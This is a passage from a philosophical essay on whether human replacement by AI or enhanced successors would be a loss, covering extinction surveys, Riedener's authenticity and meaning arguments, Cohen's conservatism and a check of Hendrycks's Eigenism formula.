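Panickssery can avoid most of this argument by claiming less. A debunking argument challenges the justification for a *belief*. If someone likes sweet fruit and learns that a taste for sugar helped her ancestors survive, she has not discovered a mistake, because she never claimed that sweetness was objectively best. The same is true of someone who wants humans to continue but doesn't claim that this would be objectively best.

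Street thinks that moral truth depends on our attitudes, and Kahane observes that, if so, the evolutionary origin of those attitudes does not discredit them. Partiality would still be justified, and pain would still be bad. Kahane suspects that many people would find this view more attractive than an objective morality that required impartiality and gave us no grounds for thinking that suffering is bad.

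But someone who offers only a preference can no longer say that Larry Page is mistaken if he would be content with digital heirs, only that he wants something different. They also can't give posthumans a reason to share the preference. And a preference does not settle what we may do to others. A reader commenting on *The Psychology of Speciesism*, a blog post by the psychologist Lucius Caviola, remarks that even if we needn't justify feeling partial to humans, we still have to justify much of what we do because of it.

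She can still object to engineers who offer to remove the preference, because she wants there to be human descendants, not merely to have her wishes satisfied, whatever they turn out to be.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an opinion piece about utilitarians at AI companies, tries to derive a moral theory from the same feelings. It recommends "Eigenism", which gives more weight to people's well-being the more closely they are connected to us, and cites the theory's fit with most people's intuitions as support. The debunking argument therefore applies again, because the essay uses those intuitions as evidence. The essay also argues that it would be undemocratic to let a moral outlook that most people reject steer such a powerful technology. That argument depends on what the public thinks, as does Panickssery's expectation that most people share her wish for the species to continue.

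### What people say about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, first asked 183 Americans about human extinction, and 78 per cent called it bad. Their main experiments adapted a question from Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes:

- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population
- a catastrophe that kills everyone.

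Most people ranked the three outcomes in that order. Schubert and colleagues then asked those who did whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. People who choose the last two regard extinction as uniquely bad, much worse than a disaster from which humanity could recover.

The experiment had five versions, and each participant saw only one. In the second, the victims were zebras. In the third, the catastrophe killed nobody but left people unable to have children. The fourth reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. In the fifth, if humanity survived, it would have a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way". The participants were 1,251 British people, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. Participants in the last two groups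 saw either the first or the fifth version.

| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

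Few people found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version, probably because they were thinking about the billions of deaths, and the death toll is nearly as high when 80 per cent of people die as when everyone does. Their answers changed a great deal when they thought about the future instead. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

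The infertility version is the closest to Scheffler's infertile world and to the gradual dying out that Derek Shiller recommends. More British participants found extinction uniquely bad in that version than in the basic one, but the increase among Americans was small enough to be due to chance. Even among the British, fewer than half found it uniquely bad. This is some evidence against the idea that nearly everyone cares more about the human line than about the people now alive.

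The very good future had a much larger effect, but the experiment doesn't show why. Participants in that version read both that people would be much happier than today and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Someone who cared only about happiness would have reason to find extinction uniquely bad, and so would someone who cared about culture or human descendants. No version mentioned a successor that could take our place.

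More recent results are similar. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that between 66 and 70 per cent of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample said extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. Between 6 and 10 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Participants agreed most strongly with three reasons for thinking it bad: the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. Most assumed extinction would involve a great deal of suffering, but on average they still considered it bad if it involved none. When Americans ranked eight social issues by importance, preventing extinction came sixth, just behind law and order.

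A smaller study, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, comes closer to separating the continuation of humanity from the good in people's lives. Participants compared a population of a million that lasts 300,000 years with a population of a billion that lasts 300 years. The total number of people and their happiness were the same in both cases, so a strict utilitarian should have been indifferent, but participants preferred the longer history. Many people therefore seem to want humanity to last for reasons besides welfare, though the result does not show whether they want human bodies to last or would be content with artificial minds that carried on the culture.

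### What people say about artificial minds

Evidence suggests that people favour humans over other animals for more than their abilities. Caviola reports that people would much rather help a human with a severe mental disability than a chimpanzee, even when they believe the chimpanzee is more intelligent and more capable of suffering. This supports Bernard Williams's description of how we think. It gives less support to his contrast between this preference and racism, because Caviola and his colleagues also found that people who favour humans more strongly tend to score higher on racism and sexism. But this correlation does not show that the attitudes are equally wrong.

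Surveys about digital minds have mostly asked whether such minds will exist. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Brad Saad surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy and forecasting. The median expert gave a 90 per cent chance that computers can in principle have subjective experience, and a 65 per cent chance that someone will create one that does by 2100. The experts disagreed about whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad overall. The survey may have overrepresented experts who think digital minds are likely or important.

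The public is far more sceptical. In an interview for PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola says only about 23 per cent of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible even in principle. According to PRISM's summary, people deny consciousness even to a perfect computer emulation of a whole brain. Such doubts would make a simple poll about replacement hard to interpret, because someone who rejected artificial heirs might be loyal to humans, or might care only about happiness and believe machines can't have any.

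*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) includes a question about whether the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience should be protected. That is closer to the moral question, but someone can want to protect a machine's welfare, as most people want to protect a dog's, and still give it much less weight than a human's. In a poll of 3,008 American voters that Jain (2026) discusses in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. The 25 per cent in the title are voters who thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues, which does not show that they don't care. The poll also had no question about whether worthy successors would make up for extinction.

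The researcher Andrew Critch has estimated that about 10 per cent of people who work in AI are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, and about 5 per cent because they think AI would be fitter to survive. AI Frontiers repeats these figures, but they are one person's estimates, not survey results.

Nobody seems to have asked people directly, in a good survey, whether replacement by AI or by enhanced humans would be bad. Researchers would need to tell participants that the successors were conscious and lived well, and that nobody had died to make room for them. They could then vary one thing at a time, such as whether the successors descended from us or knew our music. If people still preferred human descendants when everything else was equal, we could be fairly confident that they valued the lineage itself.

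Even a large majority would not show that this preference was correct. If evolution gave nearly all of us the same bias, we would expect nearly all of us to agree, just as Kahane's cult members agree that their leader is great. Agreement would be better evidence if people had reached it independently and from different starting points, but everyone who answers these surveys is human and so could share the same bias. For someone like Panickssery, who claims only to have a preference, a majority would still matter in practice, because it would mean she had many allies in trying to keep a human future.

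## Whether we can care about art and goods we could not appreciate

Researchers can more easily ask people how much they would mind if nobody in the far future knew our music than how much they would mind losing an art that no one has imagined yet. If our successors last long enough, most of what makes their lives good may be just as hard for us to imagine. Riedener thinks this gives us a reason to care less about them than about living strangers, which kinship cannot provide. He first posted the argument in 2023 and published it in 2025 in the collection *Essays on Longtermism*, and people have begun to reply.

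### Schmusic and other unknown goods

Riedener assumes an objective list theory of welfare, with friendships, achievements and virtues among the goods on the list. He also assumes that people living ten or a hundred thousand years from now will have relationships, projects, art and characters radically different from ours. We have almost no idea how they will differ, and we can influence them only very indirectly. He calls this the assumption of unknown differences.

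His best example is "schmusic", performances in which magnets of different sizes move around the audience in patterns. Our descendants might go to these if they could sense magnetic fields. They might also merge with their partners, as the ultimate form of friendship or sex. If everyone were automatically reasonable and happy, courage and compassion might have no use, and the main virtue might be "post-humaneness". These examples stand in for the real goods, which nobody today can describe.

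Longtermists often make the second assumption themselves, so they can hardly call it unfair. Riedener quotes Toby Ord's suggestion that our descendants might discover entirely new categories of value, and Nick Bostrom's description of their lives as "Beyond dreams. Beyond imagination." Ord and Bostrom meant these ideas as reasons to look forward to the future.

The assumption is about how different our descendants are from us, and time matters only because differences tend to build up. So the argument should apply to altered humans or artificial minds in the next century if they are different enough from us, but not to people in a million years who live much as we do.

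We may be better at appreciating distant art than Riedener supposes. In *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism* (2025), the playwright Ben Yeoh points out that the paintings in the Chauvet cave still move people after tens of thousands of years, although every institution their makers knew has gone. This shows that later people can appreciate earlier art, but Riedener asks whether the painters could have cared about ours. The painters were also human and had eyes like ours, while we share no such sense with an audience for schmusic.

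A response to Riedener in EA Forum's *'Essays on Longtermism' Competition* (2025) argues that goods can change their form and remain the same goods. Early hominids could not have conceived of a video call, but they would have understood wanting company. Similarly, whatever led people to paint caves may also lead us to make films. If so, we may already know the main kinds of goods in our successors' lives, even if we can't guess what forms they will take.

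### Leah and the authenticity argument

Riedener imagines Leah, who teaches Zen in Melbourne. She leads meditations and organises retreats, having taken up Zen through a former partner. One day she admits to herself that she finds the sitting and breathing tedious, has never felt the clarity of mind she praises and doesn't really understand the philosophy. She feels at home in her modern dance classes. Something seems wrong with her life, and Riedener's explanation is that it is inauthentic. His argument runs roughly as follows:

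1. An action is inauthentic to the extent that it responds to a value the person does not genuinely appreciate.
2. To appreciate a value genuinely, we need fitting feelings, desires or beliefs about it, and we must have them because we grasp what makes the thing valuable.
3. If an objective list theory is true, to care about far-future people's welfare we should care about the objective goods in their lives.
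4. We cannot grasp what will make those goods valuable, because we cannot even imagine most of them.
5. So acting for the sake of far-future welfare is inauthentic, and much more so than acting for the sake of living strangers.
6. Inauthenticity counts against an action or weakens our reasons for it. Other things equal, we therefore have less reason to promote the welfare of far-future people.

A diner who has lost their sense of taste to COVID cannot genuinely appreciate a pumpkin soup, so complimenting the chef on it would be inauthentic. Riedener claims that we have more reason to do what we can do authentically, as Leah has more reason to dance than to teach Zen. He does not think the diner's compliment is necessarily immoral.

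But part of what bothers us about Leah may be that she misleads her students. Suppose she ran the centre's bookings instead, and cheerfully told everyone that meditation did nothing for her but seemed to help other people. Her life would look much less false, although she would still be promoting a value she didn't appreciate. Someone who works to prevent human extinction is more like this honest Leah, since they don't have to pretend to enjoy schmusic. Leah might still be better off dancing, but that hardly shows that her students' benefits matter less.

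### Caring about whatever is good for them

Perhaps we can care about far-future people's welfare without knowing what it will consist in. Philosophers call caring about particular goods, such as friendship or literacy, concern *de re*, and caring about whatever fits the description "good for them" concern *de dicto*. A donor to Oxfam does not know exactly how her money will help, but her concern is still *de re*, because she knows what sort of thing makes present people's lives good and cares about things of that sort. With the far future, we don't know what the possibilities are, so our concern can only be *de dicto*.

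Riedener thinks this makes the inauthenticity worse. He compares it to celebrating Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* without knowing whether it is a work of philosophy, a painting or an orphanage. He accepts that we have some reason to care about welfare as such. Some philosophers would call this *de dicto* concern a kind of fetishism that gives us no reason to act at all, but he finds that too strong.

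A lover of art might argue that we can care about schmusic because it is presumably a kind of art, and we care about art. In response, Riedener imagines someone who finds Arnold Schönberg's music unnerving but zealously promotes it because they care about art in general, or because they love Frida Kahlo's paintings and Sophocles' tragedies. To Riedener, this seems inauthentic. He thinks art in general is valuable, if at all, because particular works are, so we cannot properly appreciate a work just because it is art.

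Riedener is probably right about the zealot. But another admirer of Kahlo might be glad that her taxes pay for a Schönberg concert, because she thinks some of the audience get from him what she gets from Kahlo. She knows from her own life what it is like for art to matter to someone, and nothing seems false about wanting that for others. If schmusic mattered to its audience in a similar way, she could want it for them too. Riedener could reply that schmusic might affect them in a way nothing like our experience of art, in which case she would lose her reason to care about it *as art*.

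Parents are a harder case for Riedener, and he does not discuss them. Suppose a man who has been deaf from birth pays for his daughter's cello lessons. He cannot appreciate what makes the music good, so on Riedener's definition he would be acting inauthentically if he were responding to the music's value. But he is responding to his daughter, whose value he does appreciate.

Darwall (2002), in *Welfare and Rational Care*, gives an account of caring that fits this father well. When we care for someone, we want their good for their sake, and the object of our care is the person. Darwall contrasts this with a desire detached from any such concern, as when people come to want money for itself because they associate it with the things it buys. If someone wanted another person's welfare in that detached way, Riedener's charge would have some force. The father's wish for "whatever is good for her"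 is also *de dicto*, but it comes from love.

Darwall defines a person's good as whatever we should want for them insofar as we care about them, so his theory starts from care and derives a list of goods from it. He also distinguishes empathy, which is imagining how things feel from another person's point of view, from sympathy, which we feel as someone who cares about them. We may be unable to empathise with a being that senses magnetic fields, but we could still feel sympathy if somebody took away its schmusic.

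Riedener could answer that the father knows his daughter and can see her excitement before a concert, whereas a person in the far future is nobody in particular. Richard Yetter Chappell's *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity* (2025) argues that this need not matter. Chappell is replying to the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, who denies that we have a duty to make the future go best, but his point also applies here. If we avoid creating someone who would be miserable, we can do so for that possible person's sake, even though they will then never exist. Chappell sees no reason why we could not likewise create a happy person for their sake.

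Those who accept an asymmetry between creating misery and creating happiness will reject that last step. Caring about people whose pleasures we cannot share still makes sense when they will exist anyway. It is less clear that such care gives us reason to ensure they exist, which is usually the longtermist's aim.

### Strange neighbours and familiar pains

We can test whether unfamiliar goods weaken our reasons to care about people by imagining people who are alive now. Suppose that a billion people on a nearby planet sense magnetic fields, adore schmusic and have no interest in anything we enjoy, and that a gas is about to kill them painlessly. They would lose years full of goods we can't appreciate. Most of us would still think this a terrible loss, and few would think it less urgent to save them because we would not enjoy schmusic. We would trust that they had something to live for. If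 that trust is enough in their case, it is hard to see why it should not be enough for people in the far future who are no stranger to us than they are.

Riedener says that if we could directly save quadrillions of our contemporaries, doing so would outweigh almost everything else. He thinks the demand is weaker when the people are both profoundly different and distant. The example suggests that difference alone does little to weaken it.

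Sacco and Andina (2023) argue in *Emotions for Future People* that we struggle to care about future generations mainly because we feel more for identified victims and have less empathy for people who are different from us. Riedener starts from the fact that we care much more about Ukrainians than about our distant descendants, and tries to justify it. If Sacco and Andina are right, people might well feel this difference in concern even if nothing justified it. This doesn't refute Riedener's argument, but it means the initial feeling supports it less.

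Hedonists can escape the authenticity argument, as Riedener concedes. We know what pleasure is like, so if it is the only thing that makes a life good, we can authentically care about it in a being whose pleasures come from moving magnets. Desire theorists can escape in a similar way, since they can care that people get what they want without sharing those wants. So the argument mostly applies to someone who prefers Future C for its inhabitants' unimaginable friendships and achievements rather than for their pleasure.

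Pain is bad on nearly any objective list theory, and agony in a million years would probably be bad in much the way it is now. So even on such a theory, the argument seems to weaken our reasons to bring about future schmusic while leaving our reasons to prevent future suffering mostly intact. Riedener does not draw this conclusion, but many people who worry about creating miserable digital minds would welcome it.

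A longtermist could also count only the futures that resemble the present. Riedener considers a chance of one in ten thousand that our descendants, if they survive, will live largely as we do. An action that affects a quadrillion people in expectation would then still affect a hundred billion whose goods we can appreciate. He replies that this would be an odd retreat for people who advertise an unimaginable future, and that life is very unlikely to stay much the same for hundreds of thousands of years. But even a very small chance may be enough for the longtermist, since a chance of one in a billion would still leave a million people.

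### Egan, Djamila and the meaning argument

Another of Riedener's arguments depends less on unfamiliar goods. In his example, Egan donates to a sperm bank in Buenos Aires. Djamila receives his sperm and raises their daughter, Imani, alone. She teaches Imani to be grateful and to care about the environment, encourages her passion for the accordion, and helps her through crises in her friendships and studies. Imani has a very good life. At fifty she finds Egan, who is delighted. He tells her that he has always thought the meaning of life was to make the world better, and that her life contributes as much meaning to his as to Djamila's.

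Egan seems to be wrong, though it isn't obvious why. Both he and Djamila contributed to Imani's life. Djamila's advantage isn't that she could expect a good result, since Egan might have known from the sperm bank's records that a child of his was likely to do well. The size of her effect can't explain it alone either. Suppose that Egan once hailed a taxi that would otherwise have run Imani over, started the pub quarrel at which her future husband's parents met, and sacked an employee who went on to give Imani the job of her life. He would then have influenced her life enormously, but Djamila would still get more meaning from her life than he would.

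According to Riedener, Egan's contributions lack the right connection to who he is. On his account, one source of meaning in a life is bringing about good things whose value *manifests* the person, meaning that it expresses their character, talents or concerns. When a vase falls and breaks, the breaking manifests its fragility, but if the owner finds a long-lost bracelet while picking up the pieces, that discovery does not. Imani's virtues and friendships manifest the dedication of her mother, Djamila, who is like a sculptor shaping her daughter's life, while Egan is more like the patron who paid for the clay.

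Djamila also worked harder, but Riedener doubts that this explains the difference. He imagines Egan struggling through the Argentinian wilderness for eighteen years to reach a hidden sperm bank, and then following Imani closely on social media with as much enjoyment as her mother. Egan's life would still seem much less meaningful than Djamila's, and perhaps rather pitiable.

Riedener argues against longtermism. Someone who invests in AI safety today might contribute to a marvellous life in a million years, but countless other causes would intervene, and the investor could not have intended the particular things that made it good. He compares this to telling a Neanderthal ancestor that our enjoyment of classical music gives as much meaning to their life as the warmth they gave their own children.

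The case also counts against bare genetic descent, because Egan is Imani's biological father. If fathering her gives him so little of the meaning that Djamila gets from raising her, we can hardly expect much from being the ancestor of someone in 3026, about thirty generations further on. A defender of lineage can reply that descendants matter for some reason other than the meaning they give our lives, but that reply doesn't help anyone who hopes to find meaning in the mere survival of their genes.

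Cultural lineage looks better, at least at first. People who carefully shaped an artificial mind's character could stand to it somewhat as Djamila stands to Imani, while someone whose old forum posts went into its training data would be more like Egan. Riedener adds that the account also works in reverse: a child's misery detracts more from the meaning of a parent's life if it manifests the parent's carelessness. People who hurriedly built a cruel successor could not excuse themselves by citing the length of the causal chain, because they would have made the first link themselves.

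To test the argument, suppose that two astronomers in different worlds each deflect an asteroid that would have killed everyone. Humanity then lasts another thousand years in the first world and another million in the second. We would probably not think the second astronomer's life noticeably more meaningful, which supports Riedener. But we might well think that she did much more good, and that if only one world could have been saved, it should have been hers. So we can have much more reason to help people in one case than in another without getting noticeably more meaning from it.

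### Self-indulgence and large numbers

Riedener argues, first, that morality cannot require us to entirely ignore the meaning of our own lives when we choose whom to help, even if considering it may seem self-indulgent. Acting for goods that do not move us can alienate us from our own lives, so we are at least sometimes permitted to put our contemporaries first.

Riedener also denies that the concern has to be about oneself. In his example, Kaya is a rising politician in Eritrea who knows from experience how a lack of education holds people back and has a talent for improving schools. She could do slightly more good by becoming a consultant and donating her earnings to improve conditions on Chinese factory farms. If she stays in politics out of commitment to her fellow Eritreans and to girls' education, she isn't thinking about herself, and Riedener finds her choice admirable.

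Few people would blame Kaya, but the example depends on the difference being slight. Chappell imagines two buttons, only one of which can be used. One sends a robot lifeguard to save a drowning person, and the other supports the arts. Some people may think it permissible for an arts lover to choose the arts button. But if the lifeguard button instead prevented a genocide, choosing the arts would be indecent. So a permission to favour our own causes seems to weaken as the stakes rise, and in the longtermist argument the stakes are enormous. Even if we counted far-future people a hundred thousand times less than ourselves, affecting a quadrillion of them would matter as much as affecting ten billion of us.

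Riedener accepts the arithmetic but rejects this way of weighing. He points out that nobody's discomfort with the longtermist argument would disappear if the future contained a thousand times more people, so the objection isn't that the numbers are too small. He thinks that at some point, in some contexts, our contemporaries should come first however many future people are at stake. He asks us to imagine Kaya making every decision by its effects on the very long run, including her job, her votes, how she spends her free time and whether to betray someone's trust. Her friends and the schools of Asmara would matter only as tie-breakers. He thinks nobody can demand such a life of her, and that it isn't even the life she has most reason to live.

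This is persuasive about a whole life, but Riedener does not say where the priority begins, which he admits is hard to specify. His view allows much longtermist action. He thinks we should spend much more on the long-term future than we do now, partly because of the number of people in it, and that the United States should spend more on AI safety as well as helping Ukraine.

Others have proposed ways to keep large numbers from deciding the matter without a strict priority. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen discusses the Stakes Principle, on which moral constraints and personal permissions tend to lose their importance when the stakes are high. A reader of Chappell's essay attributes to Mogensen the objection that benefits to many people may add up when we ask which outcome is best, but not when we ask how strong our reasons are. Yeoh borrows Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a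 par", meaning that neither is better, they are not equal, and it is rational to choose either. That would suit Kaya's choice between schools and farm animals. It is less convincing when one option keeps improving, because an option made a billion times better ought eventually to be better than the other.

The essay *Longtermism, authenticity, and where the burden should fall* suggests a division of labour. Individuals would live in ways they find meaningful, while governments, universities and foundations would take on the heaviest duties to the far future, because institutions can act impartially without becoming alienated. This exposes a gap in Riedener's argument, since his opening example is a choice by the American government, which has no inner life that its policies could be untrue to. He could reply that its citizens and officials have inner lives, but spending a few hours' worth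 of their earnings each year, through taxes, on strangers' schmusic would hardly make anyone's life inauthentic.

### Art we could come to appreciate

If Riedener is right, people who value their successors for their art have much less to care about than they may have thought. They can care authentically about successors who play our music, or who make something we could learn to love. But they have little reason, as lovers of art, to care that some remote civilisation will have an art of its own.

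Among the three futures, this favours B, where artificial minds continue our music and literature. B has a welfare level of 50 and C has 100. If we gave welfare we can appreciate more than twice the weight of other welfare, and none of C's were of that kind, B would be better even if its art had no value beyond the lives it enriched. But some of what makes life good in C is probably familiar. If 60 of its 100 units came from things like friendship, knowledge of physics and freedom from pain, C would be better than B even if we ignored the other 40. A is a bad future for an art lover because its people make nothing we would recognise as art, and Egan's example suggests that their genes are a poor substitute.

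B's advantage might not last either. If its minds kept composing for a hundred thousand years, their music could become as foreign to us as schmusic, even if every generation loved what the next one wrote. Someone who loves the blues might say they want the tradition to go wherever its players take it. This seems sincere, and it resembles a good composition teacher's hope that her students will write things she could never have thought of. But the teacher expects to recognise what they write as music. Wanting the tradition to continue even if it became schmusic would be closer to the deaf father's hope for his daughter, which depends on caring about her, not about the cello.

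Much also depends on what counts as being able to "come to" appreciate something. Many people who dislike Schönberg at first grow to love him after months of listening. Schmusic would require a new sense, but if surgeons could give us one, we might learn to enjoy it as some deaf people learn to enjoy music with an implant. Riedener's definition is stricter, because it counts only what we appreciate now. That seems too strict for art, since people often support young artists whose work they don't yet understand. The looser test, whether we could come to appreciate something, fails only when we would have to change so much that none of our present tastes survived. The new being might love schmusic, but that would be little evidence of whether we had any reason to want it.

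Riedener allows for another concern that does not depend on how many people the future contains. The flourishing of humanity as a species might be valuable in itself, and we might be able to appreciate that value now and help bring it about. He doubts that it could outweigh everything nearer to us. This concern would appeal to people who value lineage or culture, but they would have to explain why it should count as *our* species flourishing if minds that sense magnetic fields enjoyed art not derived from ours.

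## Whether replacement by better beings would be a loss

Someone who thinks the flourishing of humanity is valuable in itself can admit that other beings would flourish more, and still be sorry to see them take our place. In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends this attitude towards valuable things in general. He argues for a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. Cohen was a left-wing political philosopher, and his conservatism had little to do with party politics.

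### Keeping what is valuable

Cohen rejects the view that valuable things matter only for the amount of value in them, and that we should give up any of them for something that has more. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates his objection with an example. Suppose Michelangelo had carved his David from a unique material, and later realised that he could use the same material for an even more beautiful Eve. Everyone agrees that Eve would be better, and he is certain to succeed. On Cohen's view, we should still refuse to let him destroy David, because we should value that particular statue and not just its beauty.

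Cohen also thinks we can value something because of its special relation to us. A family may keep a shaky table that a much-loved relative built, even though a new one would be better and nobody else would want theirs.

The bias has limits. Pugh and colleagues describe a family whose old dog, Jessie, is slow with arthritis. They could put her down and take in a puppy that would be more fun for the children, but then they would be failing to value Jessie. If she were blind, deaf and in pain, they might be right to put her down, though they should still mourn her. Cohen accepts that enough new value can justify a replacement, but he thinks we should lament what we lose. He admits that conservatives accept less value overall to keep the valuable things they already have.

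It is unclear how much these cases prove. Many people love David, and the statue has been part of the history of art for five centuries, so standard theories of value can also explain why destroying it would be bad. *Conservatism Reconsidered* argues that our judgments about Cohen's own cases do not favour his theory over standard ones, though it offers another case that would support his theory for people who share his attitude.

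A second story from Pugh and colleagues suggests that history matters more than mere existence. This time, Michelangelo has enough material to carve Eve without destroying David. As soon as he finishes her, he thinks of a still better statue, which he could make only by destroying her. Few of us would mind losing Eve nearly as much as losing David, even though she is more beautiful, because she has no history with us yet.

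Humanity has a long history, but its successors would eventually have one too. If artificial minds had lived in the galaxy for a million years, a conservative would have good reason to protect them from humans who wanted to take the galaxy back. So Cohen's argument does not show that humans are especially valuable, except to one another. He thought we have reason to preserve human beings because of the kind of value they have, and also because "they are us", a phrase Pugh and colleagues quote.

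### Humanity as the thing to keep

Conservatism protects things that exist, and the people of 3026 do not exist yet. If everyone now alive died of old age while artificial minds took over, nobody would have destroyed an existing person to make room for a better one, but humanity would end. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that some philosophers regard humanity itself as an appropriate object of conservative valuing.

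In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which he prefers, is that humanity has final value and that trying to sustain it is the appropriate response to that value.

These reasons support populations of very different sizes. Someone who values tigers for their own sake wants tigers to continue to exist, but need not want as many as possible. Someone who values humanity in the same way might be content with ten million people living well for as long as the stars last. Someone who wanted to maximise happy lives would think this a terrible waste, because the galaxy could support far more people.

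Frick's view supports the claim that the human line has a value even aliens should recognise, as they might recognise the value of an original painting. But we would have to know what counts as the line's survival. Finneron-Burns points out in *'Humanity'* that philosophers use the word in many ways, without clear agreement. If the species has final value, artificial minds cannot preserve the species, even if they play our music well. If a way of life with language, argument and art has final value, then Future B might preserve more of it than Future A, which has no recognisable art.

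### Plastic forests and better forests

In 2026, an essayist who opposes successionism used the example of a forest to show what can go wrong when we replace something we love with something supposed to have more of the same qualities. You are walking in a forest when a stranger tells you that plastic plants and drones could be greener and have more birds. You say that you like real plants because they grow, smell nice, shelter insects and rustle in the wind. The stranger replies that advanced technology could provide more of all that, and that you are depriving future generations of "infinitely plantier plants".

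The essayist thinks people make the same mistake when they name a single property, such as complexity, as the source of all value. By one standard mathematical measure, random noise is as complex as anything can be, so anyone trying to maximise complexity would fill the universe with static. If we cannot list everything we like about a forest, we are even less likely to list everything that matters about love or happiness.

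One reader replied that plastic makes the case too easy and described a forest that really would be better. Its trees are as big as coastal redwoods and carry soil and small animals high in their branches, and some produce peaches or walnuts. It has fireflies and glowing mushrooms but no ticks or mosquitoes, and its bears never attack people. The reader added that most American forests are hardly original anyway, since less than 1 per cent of the old growth in the east survives and a fungus has all but wiped out the American chestnut. The reader would happily replace many ordinary forests with this kind, but not all of them, because variety is valuable too.

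The forest example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that no replacement could be an improvement. But the better forest is still a forest, and the reader keeps some of the old ones. Someone who loves forests would need a further argument to give up all of them for a splendid coral reef. Healthier and kinder humans would be like the better forest, whereas an artificial civilisation might be more like the reef.

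The essayist also distinguishes two kinds of successionism. Control successionists think humans should not steer the future. Experiential successionists think a universe in which only AIs have experiences could be good, and perhaps better than one with humans in it. Someone who wants wise AIs to govern a galaxy full of people is a control successionist but not an experiential one. The essayist finds mild versions of control successionism reasonable, since incorruptible AIs might improve on our bureaucracies, but rejects experiential successionism.

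The essayist recommends "a certain territoriality" as an antidote to both. On this view, people may defend their own part of the world without first proving that they deserve it. The reader who described the better forest asked why AIs should not be territorial too, and claim the whole universe. Bernard Williams's defence against the visitors from space has the same limitation, because loyalty gives humans a reason to resist but not the visitors a reason to stop.

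### Checking Eigenism

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks tries to turn this kind of loyalty into a formula that humans and AIs could both use. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, writes a community's interest as

*S* = Σ *c* × *w*

Here *w* is how well each being's life is going, and *c* is how closely that being is connected to the community. To find *c*, we can think of the community's identity as a mosaic whose tiles are pieces of information, such as memories, customs and skills. Beings who carry the same tile split the credit for it equally, so the last speaker of a language gets all the credit for that language, while each of a billion English speakers gets a billionth of the credit for English. The credit for the whole mosaic adds up to 1.

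Hendrycks argues that dividing credit in this way prevents replacement. The derivation concerns *N* existing members with lives at level *w* and *M* newcomers with lives at level *v*. The newcomers carry only generic tiles, such as a common language, which make up a fraction *g* of the mosaic. When they arrive, they take part of the credit for those tiles from the existing members, so the community's interest changes by

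*g* × *M*/(*N* + *M*) × (*v* − *w*)

Suppose there are a billion humans at 50 and *g* is 0.2. If 99 billion AIs then arrive with lives barely worth living, at 1, *S* falls from 50 to about 40.3. More such AIs would lower it slightly further, so no number of them could make up for the dilution. Derek Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one that flourished. Hendrycks offers this result as an answer to it, and the algebra is correct for that purpose.

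But the change is negative only because *v* is less than *w*. If the newcomers were at 100, like the minds in Future C, *S* would rise to 59.9. Adding strangers who are happier than we are therefore raises *S*, and successionists have such newcomers in mind.

The derivation also doesn't cover replacing existing people, only adding newcomers. If the humans disappeared, the AIs would hold all the credit for the generic tiles, and the rest of the mosaic would be lost. With the AIs at 100, *S* would be 0.2 × 100 = 20, well below 50, so replacement would be a loss however many AIs there were. It would be a gain if the AIs' lives were above 250, as those of super-beneficiaries might be. If the AIs had absorbed four fifths of the mosaic, including people's letters and private memories, that threshold would fall to 62.5.

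Eigenism therefore makes replacement harder to justify but does not rule it out. The more of our culture and memories the successors inherit, the easier replacement is to justify. This view is close to valuing a cultural lineage, and people who care about biological descent may find that it protects the wrong thing.

Another odd result is that *S* behaves like an average, because it divides a fixed amount of credit. A community of ten billion people at 50 scores no higher than one of a billion at 50. If someone's life is good but below average, and nearly everything they know is common knowledge, their death will raise *S* because their credit passes to happier people, unless grief offsets the gain. Hendrycks suggests giving extra protection to members who carry irreplaceable information, but that would do little for such a person.

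### Whether gradual change is better

Nina Panickssery's objection to replacement depends partly on how it happens. She accepts very gradual change if each generation endorses the next and nobody is "replaced" at any particular moment. She thinks our evolution from apes was acceptable in this way, and contrasts it with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

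Speed itself matters less to her. Suppose a computer could faithfully simulate her family and their evolution at enormous speed, and their descendants then left the simulation to repopulate the world. She thinks this might be fine, provided that every generation in between had a full life, because she values her children for themselves and not for their ability to produce grandchildren. She is unsure whether she would edit her own genes one by one until she had become her own remote descendant, but she leans towards doing so if she could think seriously about each step and endorse it.

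Cohen was less relaxed about a similar case, in which a man who is already partly artificial finds and replaces the defective parts of his body, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes. Cohen called this "surely a ghastly scenario", though Pugh and colleagues doubt that it is. The man chooses every step and seems to benefit, so if the scenario is ghastly, gradual change and consent are not enough to make such replacement acceptable.

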